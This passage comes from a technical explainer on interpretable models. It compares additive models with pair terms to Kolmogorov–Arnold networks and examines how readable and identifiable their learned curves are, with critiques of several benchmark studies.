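Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) found a similar divide in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, which compared interpretable methods on 216 data sets. For numerical outcomes, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, were consistently the most accurate. For yes-or-no outcomes, no method consistently led. The study did not include black-box models, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model.

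Limiting a model to pairwise interactions does seem to reduce accuracy for some numerical outcomes. *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov–Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* (Cheon, Joo and Lee, 2026) compares an EBM with a model that can combine more than two inputs. On 35 tasks with numerical outcomes, the second model's error was 29% lower on average. It was clearly lower on 21 tasks and higher on two. But main and pair effects explained a median of 99.2% of the variance in that model's predictions, so some of the gain may come from better curves and pair surfaces. On 32 yes-or-no tasks, the two models performed about equally well.

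The type of outcome probably explains only part of this divide. Pair terms helped a great deal on the letter task, which has a yes-or-no outcome with almost no noise. In medical or financial data, chance accounts for much of the outcome, so a subtle interaction is harder to learn and less useful for prediction.

### Surfaces that nobody can check

Koike argues that people can look at a GA2M's heat maps but cannot judge them. The surfaces that EBMs and similar models learn have irregular contours and sharp local fluctuations, so an expert can't easily compare them with what is known about the subject. Koike's example is an EBM that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. Even with far fewer pair terms than the default, it has so many plots that the model as a whole is hard to grasp, and its curves for age and ticket price are irregular.

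The proposed alternative, a bivariate additive model (BAM), builds the score from a small number of smooth hills and valleys. Each one depends on two inputs and has the form

f = a · exp(−½(u₁² + u₂²))

where a is the height, which is negative for a valley. The contours are roughly elliptical, and u₁ and u₂ are the distances from the centre along the two axes of the ellipse, divided by the width in that direction. The widths can differ on the two sides of the centre, so a hill can be steep on one side and gentle on the other. Eight numbers describe the whole surface: the height, two coordinates for the centre, an angle and four widths. A heat map in the lateral-spreading EBM has 900 cells.

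The model learns which inputs to pair by gradually narrowing each axis of a hill to a single input, as NODE-GAM does for its trees. If both axes end up with the same input, the hill becomes an ordinary curve of that input.

A BAM for the Titanic data has a constant and three components: a hill that raises the score for women in first class, a valley that lowers it for adults in third class, and a hill that raises it for women travelling without a spouse or siblings. For one passenger, the constant is −0.010 and the components are 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097, in that order. They add up to a score of −1.92, almost all of it from the valley. That score corresponds to a 13% chance of survival.

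With 15 components, the model's error for bike rentals was 66.0, well below the 99.8 of an EBM without pair terms but above the 49.4 of one with them. For house prices and wine, its errors of 0.589 and 0.721 were higher than those of the EBM without pair terms. Its AUC was slightly lower than that EBM's on two of the yes-or-no tasks and slightly higher on the Titanic data, though the Titanic difference was much smaller than the variation between test rounds. Koike describes the model's performance as comparable to that of standard GAMs, which is fair for most of the data sets, though the model's simplicity does reduce its accuracy.

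A model built from simple surfaces can still be hard to read as a whole. Sex and class each appear in two of the three Titanic components, so a reader who wants to know the effect of being a woman has to combine two plots. The hills also mix main effects with interactions, much like heat maps before purification. The result of training depends strongly on the random starting point, so Koike runs it ten times and keeps the model that fits the training data best. The other runs might have produced different hills with similar accuracy, a question Koike leaves to later work. Koike also didn't test whether people understand the hills better than ordinary heat maps.

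### Three inputs and more

A term with three inputs no longer fits on one heat map. A reader would need a separate map for each value of the third input, and with 30 intervals per input, the term has 27,000 cells. Most GA2M software therefore stops at pairs, which *LIT-LVM* calls the usual "sweet spot" between flexibility and interpretability.

Main effects and pair effects can often represent much of a three-way effect. For the product x₁x₂x₃ of independent inputs that are each 0 or 1, they explain six sevenths of the variation if both values are equally likely, and more than 99.6% if each input is 1 with probability 0.9. Correlation between inputs can help them capture more, because part of a three-way effect then looks like a main effect or a pair effect. In the simulations of *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework*, models limited to pairs sometimes outperformed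 XGBoost on correlated inputs even though the true function contained a three-way interaction.

When higher-order terms are necessary, the problem is to choose a few of them. Zhang and colleagues describe the sparse interaction additive network (SIAN) of Enouen and Liu (2022), which estimates how strongly the effect of one input changes as another input changes. For two inputs, one can measure this with four values of a function F:

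F(b₁, b₂) − F(b₁, a₂) − F(a₁, b₂) + F(a₁, a₂)

The result is zero for any additive function, and for x₁x₂ it is 1 when each input goes from 0 to 1. For three inputs, one measures how much this result changes when the third input changes. SIAN uses approximations of this kind to select interactions up to a chosen order. Scalable polynomial additive models (Dubey et al., 2022) also allow higher-order interactions.

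A model with only a few interaction terms is still an exact sum of terms, and each input's effect depends only on the inputs that share a term with it. But a single five-way term can make an input's effect depend on four others whose influences don't add up separately, so a reader has to consider all of them at once. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks create interactions without explicit interaction terms, by applying a learned curve to a sum of other curves.

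## How is a Kolmogorov–Arnold network related to an additive model?

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) consists of additive models feeding into one another. Each node adds up one curve per incoming connection, just as a GAM adds up one curve per input. The smallest KAN is a GAM. Liu, Wang and colleagues introduced the current design in *KAN* (2024) as an alternative to ordinary neural networks, claiming that it is more accurate and easier to read on small scientific problems.

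### The KAN layer

A KAN replaces the weight on each connection (or edge) of an ordinary network with a learned curve, called an edge function, and its nodes only add. If one layer has the values x₁ to xₙ, the value of node j in the next layer is

hⱼ = φⱼ₁(x₁) + φⱼ₂(x₂) + … + φⱼₙ(xₙ)

When more curves follow, hⱼ is a hidden sum, and the next layer treats it as an input. Liu and colleagues give every edge function the form

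φ(x) = w_b · x/(1 + e^(−x)) + w_s · [c₁B₁(x) + c₂B₂(x) + …]

The expression x/(1 + e^(−x)), called SiLU, is a smooth function similar to ReLU: it is close to 0 for large negative x and close to x for large positive x. The part in square brackets is a B-spline with weights c, which are adjusted during training along with w_b and w_s. The spline starts close to zero, so each edge function is approximately a scaled SiLU at first and changes shape during training. A spline covers only a limited range, and the sums at hidden nodes can move outside it as the layer below changes, so the program repeatedly moves the knots to cover them.

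A KAN's shape is a list of the number of nodes in each layer. A [2, 5, 1] KAN has two inputs, five hidden nodes and one output, so it has 2 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 15 edge functions.

### From a sum of curves to a deep network

The table shows how the formula grows with each layer. The last column gives the number of curves for ten inputs and five nodes in each wide hidden layer.

| Shape | Output | Curves |
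|---|---|---|
| [n, 1] | Σ φₚ(xₚ) | 10 |
| [n, 1, 1] | Φ(Σ φₚ(xₚ)) | 11 |
| [n, m, 1] | Σ Φ_q(h_q), where h_q = Σ φ_qp(xₚ) | 55 |
| [n, m, m, 1] | The same formula, with the first layer's hidden sums as its inputs | 80 |

An [n, 1] KAN is an additive model whose shape functions are each a spline plus a SiLU term. With a fixed link function, such as the log-odds, it is an ordinary GAM and has all four of a GAM's properties.

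An [n, 1, 1] KAN is an additive model with a learned link. In Liu and colleagues' standard example, exp(sin(πx) + y²), the inner functions are sin(πx) and y², and the outer function is the exponential. The plots of the inner functions describe the hidden sum, s, exactly. Raising y from 0 to 1 always adds 1 to s, which multiplies the output by e. If the outer function is increasing, each inner plot also shows whether a change in its input raises or lowers the output, and the other inputs affect only the size of the change. But the outer function in a KAN need not be increasing. If it is s², for example, adding 1 to s raises the output from 4 to 9 when s is 2, but lowers it from 4 to 1 when s is −2.

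An [n, m, 1] KAN is a sum of m models with learned links. Two of them are enough for a product:

xy = ½(x + y)² − ½(x² + y²)

One hidden sum is x + y, with outer function ½s², and the other is x² + y², with outer function −½s. A GA2M would show the interaction xy as a heat map, while the KAN shows it as six curves. If every outer function were a straight line, the model would be additive, because each input's inner functions could be summed into a single shape function.

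Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in the 1950s that a network of shape [n, 2n + 1, 1] can represent every continuous function of n variables on a bounded region. Almost any model can therefore be described as "built from curves of one variable". However, the curves may have to be jagged or even fractal, and many researchers dismissed the theorem as useless for machine learning because no one could learn such curves from data.

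Liu and colleagues keep the curves smooth and add layers instead. One of their test functions is

exp(½[sin(π(x₁² + x₂²)) + sin(π(x₃² + x₄²))])

The first layer can compute the two sums of squares, the second can apply a sine to each and add the results, and the third can apply the exponential. A [4, 2, 2, 1] network fitted this function much better than a [4, 9, 1] network, which has the shape the theorem gives for four inputs and more than twice as many curves.

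### Earlier models with the same structure

Statisticians studied most of these formulas long before 2024. An early method with a learned link was alternating conditional expectations (ACE), which Leo Breiman and Jerome Friedman published in 1985. It transforms the outcome rather than the sum:

θ(y) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ) + noise

If ACE's θ is strictly increasing, inverting it gives an additive model with a learned link. This model adds the noise before applying the inverse of θ, whereas a KAN trained on squared errors treats noise as added to the final prediction. If θ is a logarithm, for example, ACE assumes that noise multiplies the outcome.

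In *Rate-optimal estimation for a general class of nonparametric regression models*, Horowitz and Mammen (2007) use learned curves where a KAN does and study when data can determine all of them. Centring the inner functions, as in a GAM, does not make the curves unique, because dividing all the inner functions by ten and stretching the outer function to compensate leaves every prediction unchanged. Horowitz and Mammen therefore also fix the overall size of the inner functions, and require the outer function to increase everywhere and at least two inner functions to vary. Two must vary because, if only x₁ had an effect, a cubic inner function with a straight outer one could give the same predictions as a straight inner function with a cubic outer one. Under these conditions, only one set of curves fits a given regression function.

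To estimate the curves, they also assume that the data cover every combination of input values, which rules out extreme concurvity. For curves with two derivatives, the error then shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5), where n is the number of cases, whether the link is learned or known in advance. Halving the error takes about 5.7 times as much data, however many inputs there are. For an unrestricted function of ten inputs with the same smoothness, it would take 128 times as much.

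Projection pursuit regression resembles an [n, m, 1] KAN whose inner functions are straight lines. Friedman and Stuetzle (1980) developed it alongside backfitting in *Projection Pursuit Regression*. Each term applies a smooth curve to a weighted sum of the inputs, such as 0.8 × age + 0.6 × blood pressure. *Multidimensional Additive Spline Approximation* (Friedman, Grosse and Stuetzle, 1983) uses splines for the outer functions and fits both the splines and the weights to the data. This version can also represent the product xy, as ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)². Both papers promote the method as suited to graphical interpretation, as Liu and colleagues later did for KANs. Each curve can be plotted, but its horizontal axis is a weighted sum of inputs rather than a single input.

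In 2004, Mark Coppejans based a class of additive models on Kolmogorov's theorem. The main difference from the theorem is that Coppejans assumed smooth curves. *Kolmogorov GAM Networks are all you need!* (Polson and Sokolov, 2025) reports that if the curves have three derivatives, the error shrinks as n^(−3/7), where n is the sample size. This is the same rate as for estimating a single curve of that smoothness.

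Horowitz and Mammen's paper gives a general formula for networks that nest sums of curves to any depth. In their formula, the sums form a tree and each hidden sum feeds one curve, whereas a KAN sends each hidden sum through a separate curve to each node in the next layer. Horowitz and Mammen aimed to estimate the whole function accurately. Liu and colleagues added a standard layer that anyone can stack and train by gradient descent, and a procedure for making the resulting network small enough to read.

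### Pruning a KAN

A newly trained KAN usually has too many curves to read, so Liu and colleagues penalize unnecessary ones during training. They measure the size of an edge function by its average absolute value over the N training cases:

|φ|₁ = (1/N) Σ |φ(x)|

The size |Φ|₁ of a layer is the sum of these values over its edges. The second penalty is the layer's entropy, which measures how evenly that total is spread:

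S(Φ) = −Σ r · log r, where r = |φ|₁ / |Φ|₁ for each edge

Training then minimizes

prediction error + λ · (sum of |Φ|₁ over all layers + sum of S(Φ) over all layers)

The size penalty alone was not enough in their tests. A layer with four edges of size 0.25 has the same total size as one with a single edge of size 1 and three of size 0, but its entropy is log 4 (about 1.39) rather than 0. The entropy penalty is therefore lower for the layer that needs only one plot.

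The network diagram draws an edge of size A with an opacity proportional to tanh(3A), which is about 0.99 for a size of 1, 0.29 for 0.1 and 0.03 for 0.01. Faint edges still contribute to the model's output, so a reader who ignores them no longer has an exact description of the model. Pruning does change the model, by deleting any hidden node whose largest incoming or largest outgoing edge function has a size of 0.01 or less.

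To fit exp(sin(πx) + y²), Liu and colleagues started with a [2, 5, 1] network and pruned four of its five hidden nodes. The remaining [2, 1, 1] network has 3 curves instead of 15, and they are recognisable as a sine, a parabola and an exponential. A small network can also predict better. With 1,000 training cases, the [2, 5, 1] network began to overfit when its splines had more than about 50 intervals, while a [2, 1, 1] network could use finer splines without overfitting and reached a lower test error.

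This example has a compact answer that pruning can find. The exact structure is unknown for the Jacobian elliptic functions, which appear in the equations of a swinging pendulum. On these functions, a [2, 2, 1] KAN with six curves had a test error of 0.0073. The best KAN, with shape [2, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1], reached 0.00013 but had 16 curves in five layers.

Edge size is also an imperfect guide to importance. An edge function that always equals 2 counts as large although its input has no effect. Shrinking the inner functions and stretching the outer one to compensate leaves every prediction unchanged, but it can change the penalty, make the diagram paler and even alter the pruning result. Horowitz and Mammen designed their smoothness penalty to avoid this problem by making it depend only on the function as a whole.

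One can also start with the smallest network and add to it. Jose, Francis and Kattumannil (2025) do this in *A Structured Nonparametric Framework for Nonlinear Accelerated Failure Time Models (KAN-AFT)*, where the model predicts the logarithm of a patient's survival time. They start with an [n, 1] KAN, which is additive, and add a hidden layer only if that proves inadequate. In the additive version, an increase of 0.69 in any shape function doubles the predicted survival time for every patient. With a hidden layer, the same change in an input can affect each patient differently.

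### KAAM and Logistic-KAN

Several later models keep the KAN label but return to a single layer. *Interpretable Clinical Classification with Kolgomorov-Arnold Networks* (Almodóvar, Apellániz et al., 2025) proposes two classifiers for medical data. Logistic-KAN converts a KAN's outputs into class probabilities. The Kolmogorov–Arnold Additive Model (KAAM) does the same without a hidden layer, so each input has its own KAN block and one shape function per class. KAAM is a special case of Logistic-KAN, because the search for Logistic-KAN's best settings included the option of no hidden layer.

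The table shows F1 scores on six data sets. For a yes-or-no outcome, F1 combines the share of flagged patients who are ill with the share of ill patients the model flags. It is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that finds no ill patients. The NAM could handle only yes-or-no outcomes.

| Data set | Classes | Neural network | Logistic regression | Random forest | NAM | Logistic-KAN | KAAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
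| Heart disease | 2 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Diabetes, health survey | 3 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.82 | – | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Diabetes, hospital records | 3 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.51 | – | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Obesity level | 7 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.91 | – | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Obese or not | 2 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Breast cancer | 2 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Almodóvar and colleagues rank the models on five measures, including F1, accuracy and AUC. They give a model 1 for first place, ½ for second, ⅓ for third and so on, then average these values. Logistic-KAN comes first with 0.71 and KAAM second with 0.63, followed by the random forest with 0.48 and logistic regression with 0.43, though logistic regression ranks highest on AUC. The NAM's published average of 0.37 must be a mistake, because its average on each measure is 0.30 or lower.

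This kind of ranking ignores the size of each lead, and many of the leads here are tiny. On the heart data, the 95% intervals for F1 are 0.41 to 0.69 for Logistic-KAN, 0.34 to 0.64 for KAAM, 0.35 to 0.71 for the random forest and 0.30 to 0.58 for logistic regression. These intervals overlap too much to establish an order. On the hospital diabetes records, no model's AUC is above 0.53, so none is clearly better than guessing.

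KAAM's clearest success is on the seven obesity levels, where its interval of 0.92 to 0.98 lies far above logistic regression's 0.61 to 0.75. This shows the benefit of replacing straight lines with curves, but other GAMs also use curves. On the diabetes survey, both KANs do clearly worse than logistic regression. Most of the intervals there are less than 0.02 wide, which is too narrow for the stated sample of 1,000 people. The researchers may have used far more of the 253,680 available records.

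The neural network and the NAM have zeros on the heart data because they predicted that nobody was ill, which also explains their accuracy of 0.90, about the share of people without heart disease. Almodóvar and colleagues allowed the KANs, the random forest and logistic regression to give the rare class more weight in training, but not these two models. Class imbalance can't be the whole explanation, though, because the NAM's AUC of 0.38 is worse than guessing, and it also flagged nobody in the yes-or-no obesity data, where the classes are nearly equal in size. The NAM of Agarwal and colleagues also performed well on card fraud, which is far rarer than heart disease. A fault in the training or in the cut-off for a positive prediction seems more likely than a weakness of NAMs in general.

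Without the NAM as a contender, the comparison has no strong additive competitor. It includes no EBM or ordinary spline GAM, so the results can't show whether KAAM improves on established methods. Almodóvar and colleagues still rate KAAM's interpretability as "advanced" and that of GAMs and NAMs as merely "interpretable". They base this partly on extra tools, such as a search for past patients with similar contributions from each input. Any GAM could offer the same tools, because it also divides its score into one contribution per input.

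KAAM also converts its curves into a formula, which can be harder to read than the plots. In the formula for heart disease, age appears in two terms:

1.15 · sin(0.79 · age + 0.6) − 1.09 · sin(0.8 · age − 2.59)

Here age is measured in standard deviations from the average. The two sine terms are almost identical, although the minus sign makes them look like opposing waves, because subtracting a sine is the same as adding one shifted by half a cycle. Their sum is close to 2.24 · sin(0.8 · age + 0.58). A plot would show at once that the predicted risk rises with age and levels off a little over one standard deviation above the average.

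### Additive plots with unreadable axes

Polson and Sokolov's K-GAM is additive in a different sense. It first converts the d inputs into 2d + 1 new coordinates with a fixed rule from Kolmogorov's theorem, then fits a GAM to those coordinates:

z_q = λ₁ψ(x₁ + qa) + … + λ_dψ(x_d + qa), for q = 0 to 2d

score = g₀(z₀) + g₁(z₁) + … + g₂d(z₂d)

Here a is a small fixed shift, and ψ is the Köppen function, a fractal staircase that never decreases and is the same for every data set. In KAN terms, the model has shape [d, 2d + 1, 1] with fixed inner functions, so training learns only the outer ones.

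Polson and Sokolov tested K-GAM on the iris data, a set of flower measurements. They predicted whether a flower's sepal was longer than average from its sepal width, petal length and petal width. An ordinary GAM has three plots for this task, and K-GAM has seven. The seven curves and a constant add up exactly to the log-odds, and changing one coordinate always has the same effect on the score. But one coordinate can't change alone in a real flower. A longer petal changes all seven, so to find its effect a reader has to recalculate the coordinates, look up seven curves and add the differences. The effect also depends on the other two measurements, because every coordinate mixes all three. K-GAM is therefore exact and context-independent for the coordinates but not context-independent for the measurements. Editing one curve would change the effect of every measurement.

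The additive model of bird species had a similar gap between its plots and the original photographs, but its inputs had names, such as "orange legs", while a K-GAM coordinate has no such meaning. With three inputs, the rule gives the first a weight of 1, the second at most about 0.2 and the third at most about 0.04, so the order of the columns determines which measurement dominates. All seven coordinates are also shifted copies of the same code, which should produce strong concurvity. The fitted constant's large standard error, 54 on the log-odds scale compared with 1.4 for the ordinary GAM, is consistent with this.

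K-GAM classified 34 of the 45 test flowers correctly, and the ordinary GAM classified 42 correctly. Polson and Sokolov acknowledge that the Köppen function makes the effects of individual inputs harder to interpret. Their theorem that a GAM of this form can represent any function depends on the coordinates used, and it doesn't make the function any easier to understand.

### Boosted KANs

Mohr and Frochte (2026), in *GB–KAN*, replace the trees in gradient boosting with small KANs. Each one has the form

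f(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ φⱼ(uⱼ₁sⱼ₁(x₁) + … + uⱼₙsⱼₙ(xₙ))

where the s functions are splines, w and u are weights, and φⱼ is either ReLU or the identity, which leaves its input unchanged. With the identity, all the splines of x₁ combine into one curve, and so do those of every other input. The sum of hundreds of such KANs still has one curve per input, for the same reason that an EBM's trees do. This is the setting in which the model is interpretable, and it is additive. The KAN structure then provides smooth curves instead of steps, but no interactions.

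With ReLU, one curve per input no longer describes the model, as in the earlier example max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). Mohr and Frochte extract each input's curve by holding the other inputs at reference values. If both reference values in that example are 0, each extracted curve is zero for inputs between 0 and 1, but the model's output is 1 when both inputs are 1.

The paper is inconsistent about which version it describes. It defines its small KANs as additive and states that the inputs' contributions add up to the prediction, but it also says it will detect interactions, which an additive model can't contain. The results for California house prices suggest that the tested model was not purely additive. Its error was 0.49, compared with 0.45 for XGBoost in the same tests and 0.550 for Koike's EBM without pair terms. Different test cases could explain some of the gap between the model and that EBM,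 and Mohr and Frochte tested no EBM or NAM that would settle this. If their model did use ReLU, its published curves show each input's effect only at the chosen reference values, and they don't add up to its predictions.

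## What does a curve mean once another layer follows it?

In a GAM, the height of a curve is its contribution to the score. In a KAN with several layers, this is true only of the curves in the last layer. The height of an earlier curve is its contribution to a hidden sum, and its effect on the output depends on the curves that come after it. This makes the earlier curves harder to interpret, even in a KAN that only multiplies two numbers.

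### Two exact networks for one product

Suppose x and y lie between 1 and 2, and the function is f = xy. Two different KANs represent it without any error:

- xy = ½(x + y)² − ½(x² + y²). This network has shape [2, 2, 1] and six curves. The inner curves for x are a straight line and a parabola.
- xy = exp(log x + log y). This network has shape [2, 1, 1] and three curves. The inner curve for x is a logarithm.

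Training can produce both kinds. Liu and colleagues trained a [2, 5, 1] KAN on products, pruned it, and found that it used the first identity. Their KAN for dividing positive numbers used exp(log x − log y), which is the second network with one curve negated. Logarithms need positive inputs, so the second network would not work if x or y could be negative.

Raising x from 1 to 2 raises f by 1 when y = 1 and by 2 when y = 2. The table shows how each network computes these numbers.

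| | y = 1 | y = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First network: change in ½(x + y)² | +2.5 | +3.5 |
| First network: change in −½(x² + y²) | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| First network: change in f | +1 | +2 |
| Second network: hidden sum before and after | 0 → 0.69 | 0.69 → 1.39 |
| Second network: f before and after | 1 → 2 | 2 → 4 |

On the inner plots, the same step raises the line by 1, the parabola by 3 and the logarithm by 0.69. The line's rise matches the effect at y = 1 only by coincidence. If both lines were twice as steep and the outer function were ⅛s² instead of ½s², every prediction would stay the same, but the line would rise by 2.

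In a GAM, a reader can find the effect of this step by reading one curve at two points. The first network requires ten readings from six curves, and the second requires five readings from three.

### Slopes along a path

The chain rule from calculus gives the general reason. In a KAN with one hidden layer, each hidden sum hᵩ goes through an outer function Φᵩ, and φᵩ is the inner function that carries x into that sum. A small change in x then changes the output at the rate

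∂f/∂x = Φ₁′(h₁) · φ₁′(x) + Φ₂′(h₂) · φ₂′(x) + …

Each term belongs to one path from x to the output. It is the slope of the inner curve at x, multiplied by the slope of the outer curve at the current hidden sum. For the two networks, the rule gives

- first network: (x + y) · 1 − ½ · 2x = y
- second network: exp(log x + log y) · (1/x) = xy/x = y

Both answers are correct, but the inner plots for x don't show y, which enters through the outer slopes because the hidden sums contain it.

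A GAM has one path per input and nothing after the sum, so the second factor is always 1, and each curve has the same effect on the score whatever the other inputs are. A deeper KAN has more paths, with more slopes to multiply along each one. In the [2, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1] network that best fitted the Jacobian elliptic functions, each input reaches the output by six paths, and each path runs through five curves.

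### What the inner plots still show

How much a reader can learn from the inner plots alone depends on the network's shape and on its outer functions.

| Network | Size of an input's effect | Ratio of two inputs' effects | Direction of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One hidden node, increasing outer function | No | Yes | Yes |
| One hidden node, outer function that rises and falls | No | Yes, except where the outer function is flat | No |
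| Several hidden nodes | No | No | Only if all paths from the input agree |

With one hidden node, the ratio of two inputs' effects equals the ratio of their inner slopes, because both effects contain the same outer slope, which cancels. In the logarithmic network at x = 1 and y = 2, the inner slopes are 1 and 0.5, so a small step in x has twice the effect of the same step in y, which matches the true effects of 2 and 1. *KAN 2.0* (2024), a follow-up that extends KANs for use in science, uses this property as a test. If the ratio of two inputs' effects splits into one factor for each input, the function may be a single curve applied to a sum.

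The inner curves also still show how inputs trade off against each other. Raising x from 1 to 2 and lowering y from 2 to 1 leaves log x + log y unchanged, so the output stays the same whatever the outer function is. In a medical model of this kind, the inner plots could show a doctor which of two improvements would help a patient more, but not how much either would help.

Even when the outer function rises and falls, the inner plots show whether two inputs push the output the same way.

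Several hidden nodes can hide the direction even if each outer function only rises or only falls. In the first network, replace the outer function −½s with −s and leave everything else alone. The output becomes

½(x + y)² − (x² + y²) = −½(x − y)²

The new function has the same four inner plots as the product, so nobody could tell the two functions apart from those plots. Raising x always raises the product, but it raises the new function's output when x is below y and lowers it when x is above y.

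Editing a single input also no longer works as it does in a GAM. If someone tries to remove x by setting all its inner curves to zero, the logarithmic network gives exp(log y) = y and the first network gives ½y² − ½y² = 0, although the two networks agreed on every input before the edit. Setting each curve to its average height is less drastic, but the results still differ, with 1.5y − 0.04 from the first network and 1.47y from the second. In the logarithmic network, the edit also changes the effect of y, which used to be proportional to x.

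### Different plots of the same model

Even within one network, the inner plots are partly arbitrary. One can change a hidden sum in three ways and adjust the outer function to compensate:

- Shift: plot log x + 3 instead of log x, and use exp(s − 3).
- Rescale: use logarithms to base 10, and 10^s as the outer function. The inner curves are now 0.43 times as tall.
- Flip: plot −log x and −log y, and use exp(−s). The inner curve for x now falls, although raising x still raises the output.

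All of these are the same model as before, for every possible input.

Liu, Chatzi and Lai (2025), in *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov–Arnold Network Regression Estimators*, prove that centring the curves removes only the shifts. They also prove that, in a network with one hidden node and under conditions similar to those of Horowitz and Mammen, these three changes are the only ones that leave the network's output the same. Horowitz and Mammen's convention would therefore make the plots unique in that case.

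For several hidden nodes, Liu, Chatzi and Lai leave the question open. The product shows that the same convention would not be enough, since for any number a other than zero,

xy = [(x + ay)² − (x − ay)²] / 4a

With a = 1, the inner lines for x and y are equally steep. With a = 2, the lines for y are twice as steep as those for x. Rescaling a hidden sum cannot undo this, because it changes both inputs' curves by the same factor. *KAN 2.0* reports that a KAN trained on xy found the version with a = 1, where the inner curves for x are two straight lines, rather than the identity Liu and colleagues had found earlier, where they are a line and a parabola. The researchers worked out what the network was doing only after some thought, and call it "far from obvious".

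More data does not solve this problem. Liu, Chatzi and Lai point out that, as the sample grows, the fitted function can approach the true one while its inner curves keep flipping from one fit to the next. Accurate predictions therefore don't show that the curves have settled.

The outer plots have a different weakness. Their horizontal axis is a hidden sum, and the data may leave parts of its range almost empty, where the training error barely constrains the curve. In one set of experiments by Liu, Chatzi and Lai, some spline weights in the outer functions would have reached several hundred or several thousand without the limits, which were about 6 to 10. The program had to enforce the limit in 676 of 1,120 fits. Shading that shows data density, as in some GAM plots, would help here too, but the density of a hidden sum depends on how all the inputs occur together.

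*KAN 2.0* offers a better measure of a curve's importance than its size. The measure starts with a score of 1 at the output and works backwards. Each curve gets the score of the node it feeds, multiplied by the curve's standard deviation and divided by the node's. Rescaling a hidden sum multiplies both standard deviations by the same factor, so the score stays the same. For the function (x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)², where all four inputs matter equally, the sizes of the curves made x₃ and x₄ look more important, while the new scores were equal. The score ranks inputs, but it doesn't give the direction of an effect or its size in a particular case.

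### Accuracy against readability in knot theory

Liu and colleagues measured how much depth helps on a problem from knot theory. A knot is a closed loop in space, and its signature is a whole number that stays the same however one deforms the loop. The task is to predict the signature from the geometric quantities λ, μᵣ and μᵢ. Researchers working with Google DeepMind had earlier used a neural network to find which quantities mattered, then came up with the formula λμᵣ/(μᵣ² + μᵢ²).

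Liu and colleagues trained three KANs of increasing size and converted each into a formula by replacing every curve with a standard function, such as a sine or an exponential. The last column gives R² between each formula's values and those of the human formula, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Formula | Curves | Accuracy | Agreement with the human formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1] KAN | 3 | 62.6% | 0.897 |
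| [3, 1, 1] KAN | 4 | 71.9% | 0.934 |
| [3, 2, 1] KAN | 8 | 84.0% | 0.997 |
| Human formula | – | 83.1% | 1 |

The first KAN is additive, and its formula has one term per input:

−0.02 · sin(4.98μᵢ + 0.85) + 0.08 · |4.02μᵣ + 6.28| − 0.04 · e^(−0.88(1 − 0.45λ)²) − 0.52

The formula is inelegant, but you can read it term by term. For example, the sine term changes the result by at most 0.04, whatever the other two inputs are.

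The [3, 1, 1] formula puts the inner terms inside a tangent function, so the effect of each input depends on the others. In the [3, 2, 1] formula, every input appears twice, inside a sine, a tangent, an arctangent, a cube or an exponential, and two more exponentials enclose these terms. This formula is slightly more accurate than the human formula and gives almost the same values. But it doesn't look like a fraction, and someone who had only it would be unlikely to discover that the signature follows a simple ratio.

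Liu and colleagues did get close to the human formula, but they had to supply the missing idea. They assumed that the answer was one polynomial divided by another, and fitted such a ratio to the [3, 2, 1] network. The result was

4.76λμᵣ / (3.09μᵢ + 6.05μᵣ² + 3.54μᵢ²)

with an accuracy of 82.8%. The table contains only one formula per shape and no spread between training runs, so the small lead of the [3, 2, 1] KAN over the human formula means little. The gap of 21 percentage points between the additive KAN and the largest one is much more convincing. An additive formula cannot represent a ratio in which all three inputs interact.

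### Do retrained networks learn the same curves?

Since many sets of curves give the same predictions, two training runs could easily end with different plots. Liu and colleagues saw this in their standard example, exp(sin(πx) + y²). With some random seeds (numbers that determine a network's starting point), the pruned network was larger than necessary. The spline grid also mattered, because when it was too coarse, a single curve was not flexible enough and the network combined several instead.

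*KAN 2.0* trains a KAN to predict the relativistic mass of a moving object, which is its rest mass times γ. The factor γ depends on β, the object's speed as a fraction of the speed of light. Given rest mass, β and γ as inputs, the KAN used only rest mass and γ with one random seed, but also used β with another. At low speeds γ is close to 1 + β²/2, so β can partly replace it, which is ordinary concurvity. To find out which input was needed, the researchers deleted each in turn and retrained the network. The error was 0.00065 without γ and 0.000002 without β.

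Variation between seeds can also be useful. When the researchers trained a KAN to find a quantity that stays constant in a two-dimensional oscillator, three seeds gave three different correct answers: the energy in each of the two directions, and the angular momentum.

In real scientific problems, there is no known formula to check the curves against. *The Wrath of KAN* (2025) describes a KAN that imitates simulations of a radio signal from hydrogen in the early universe. The KAN's curves can change from one training run to the next, which the researchers say may rule out a direct connection between them and physical equations.

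*Interpretation of Crystal Energy Landscapes with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) is more optimistic. In its models of a crystal's band gap, an electronic property, the curves changed from single peaks to more complicated shapes as the network grew from [1, 3, 1] to [3, 7, 1], but hardly changed further in the largest network, [8, 17, 1]. The researchers take this as compelling evidence that the KAN learned genuine physical relationships rather than correlations. Stability is a good sign, but it cannot establish that, because a strong correlation in the data also produces a stable curve, as the asthma pattern did in two generations of pneumonia models.

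Some of the instability comes from roughness. According to *KANs need curvature* (2026), the inner functions of a KAN are generally not smooth, even if the function the network represents is. One possible reason is that a wiggle in one inner curve can cancel a wiggle in a later one. The paper proposes a penalty on curvature, which also stabilizes training with fine grids but may slightly reduce accuracy. Smoother curves are easier to read, but their effect still depends on the next layer.

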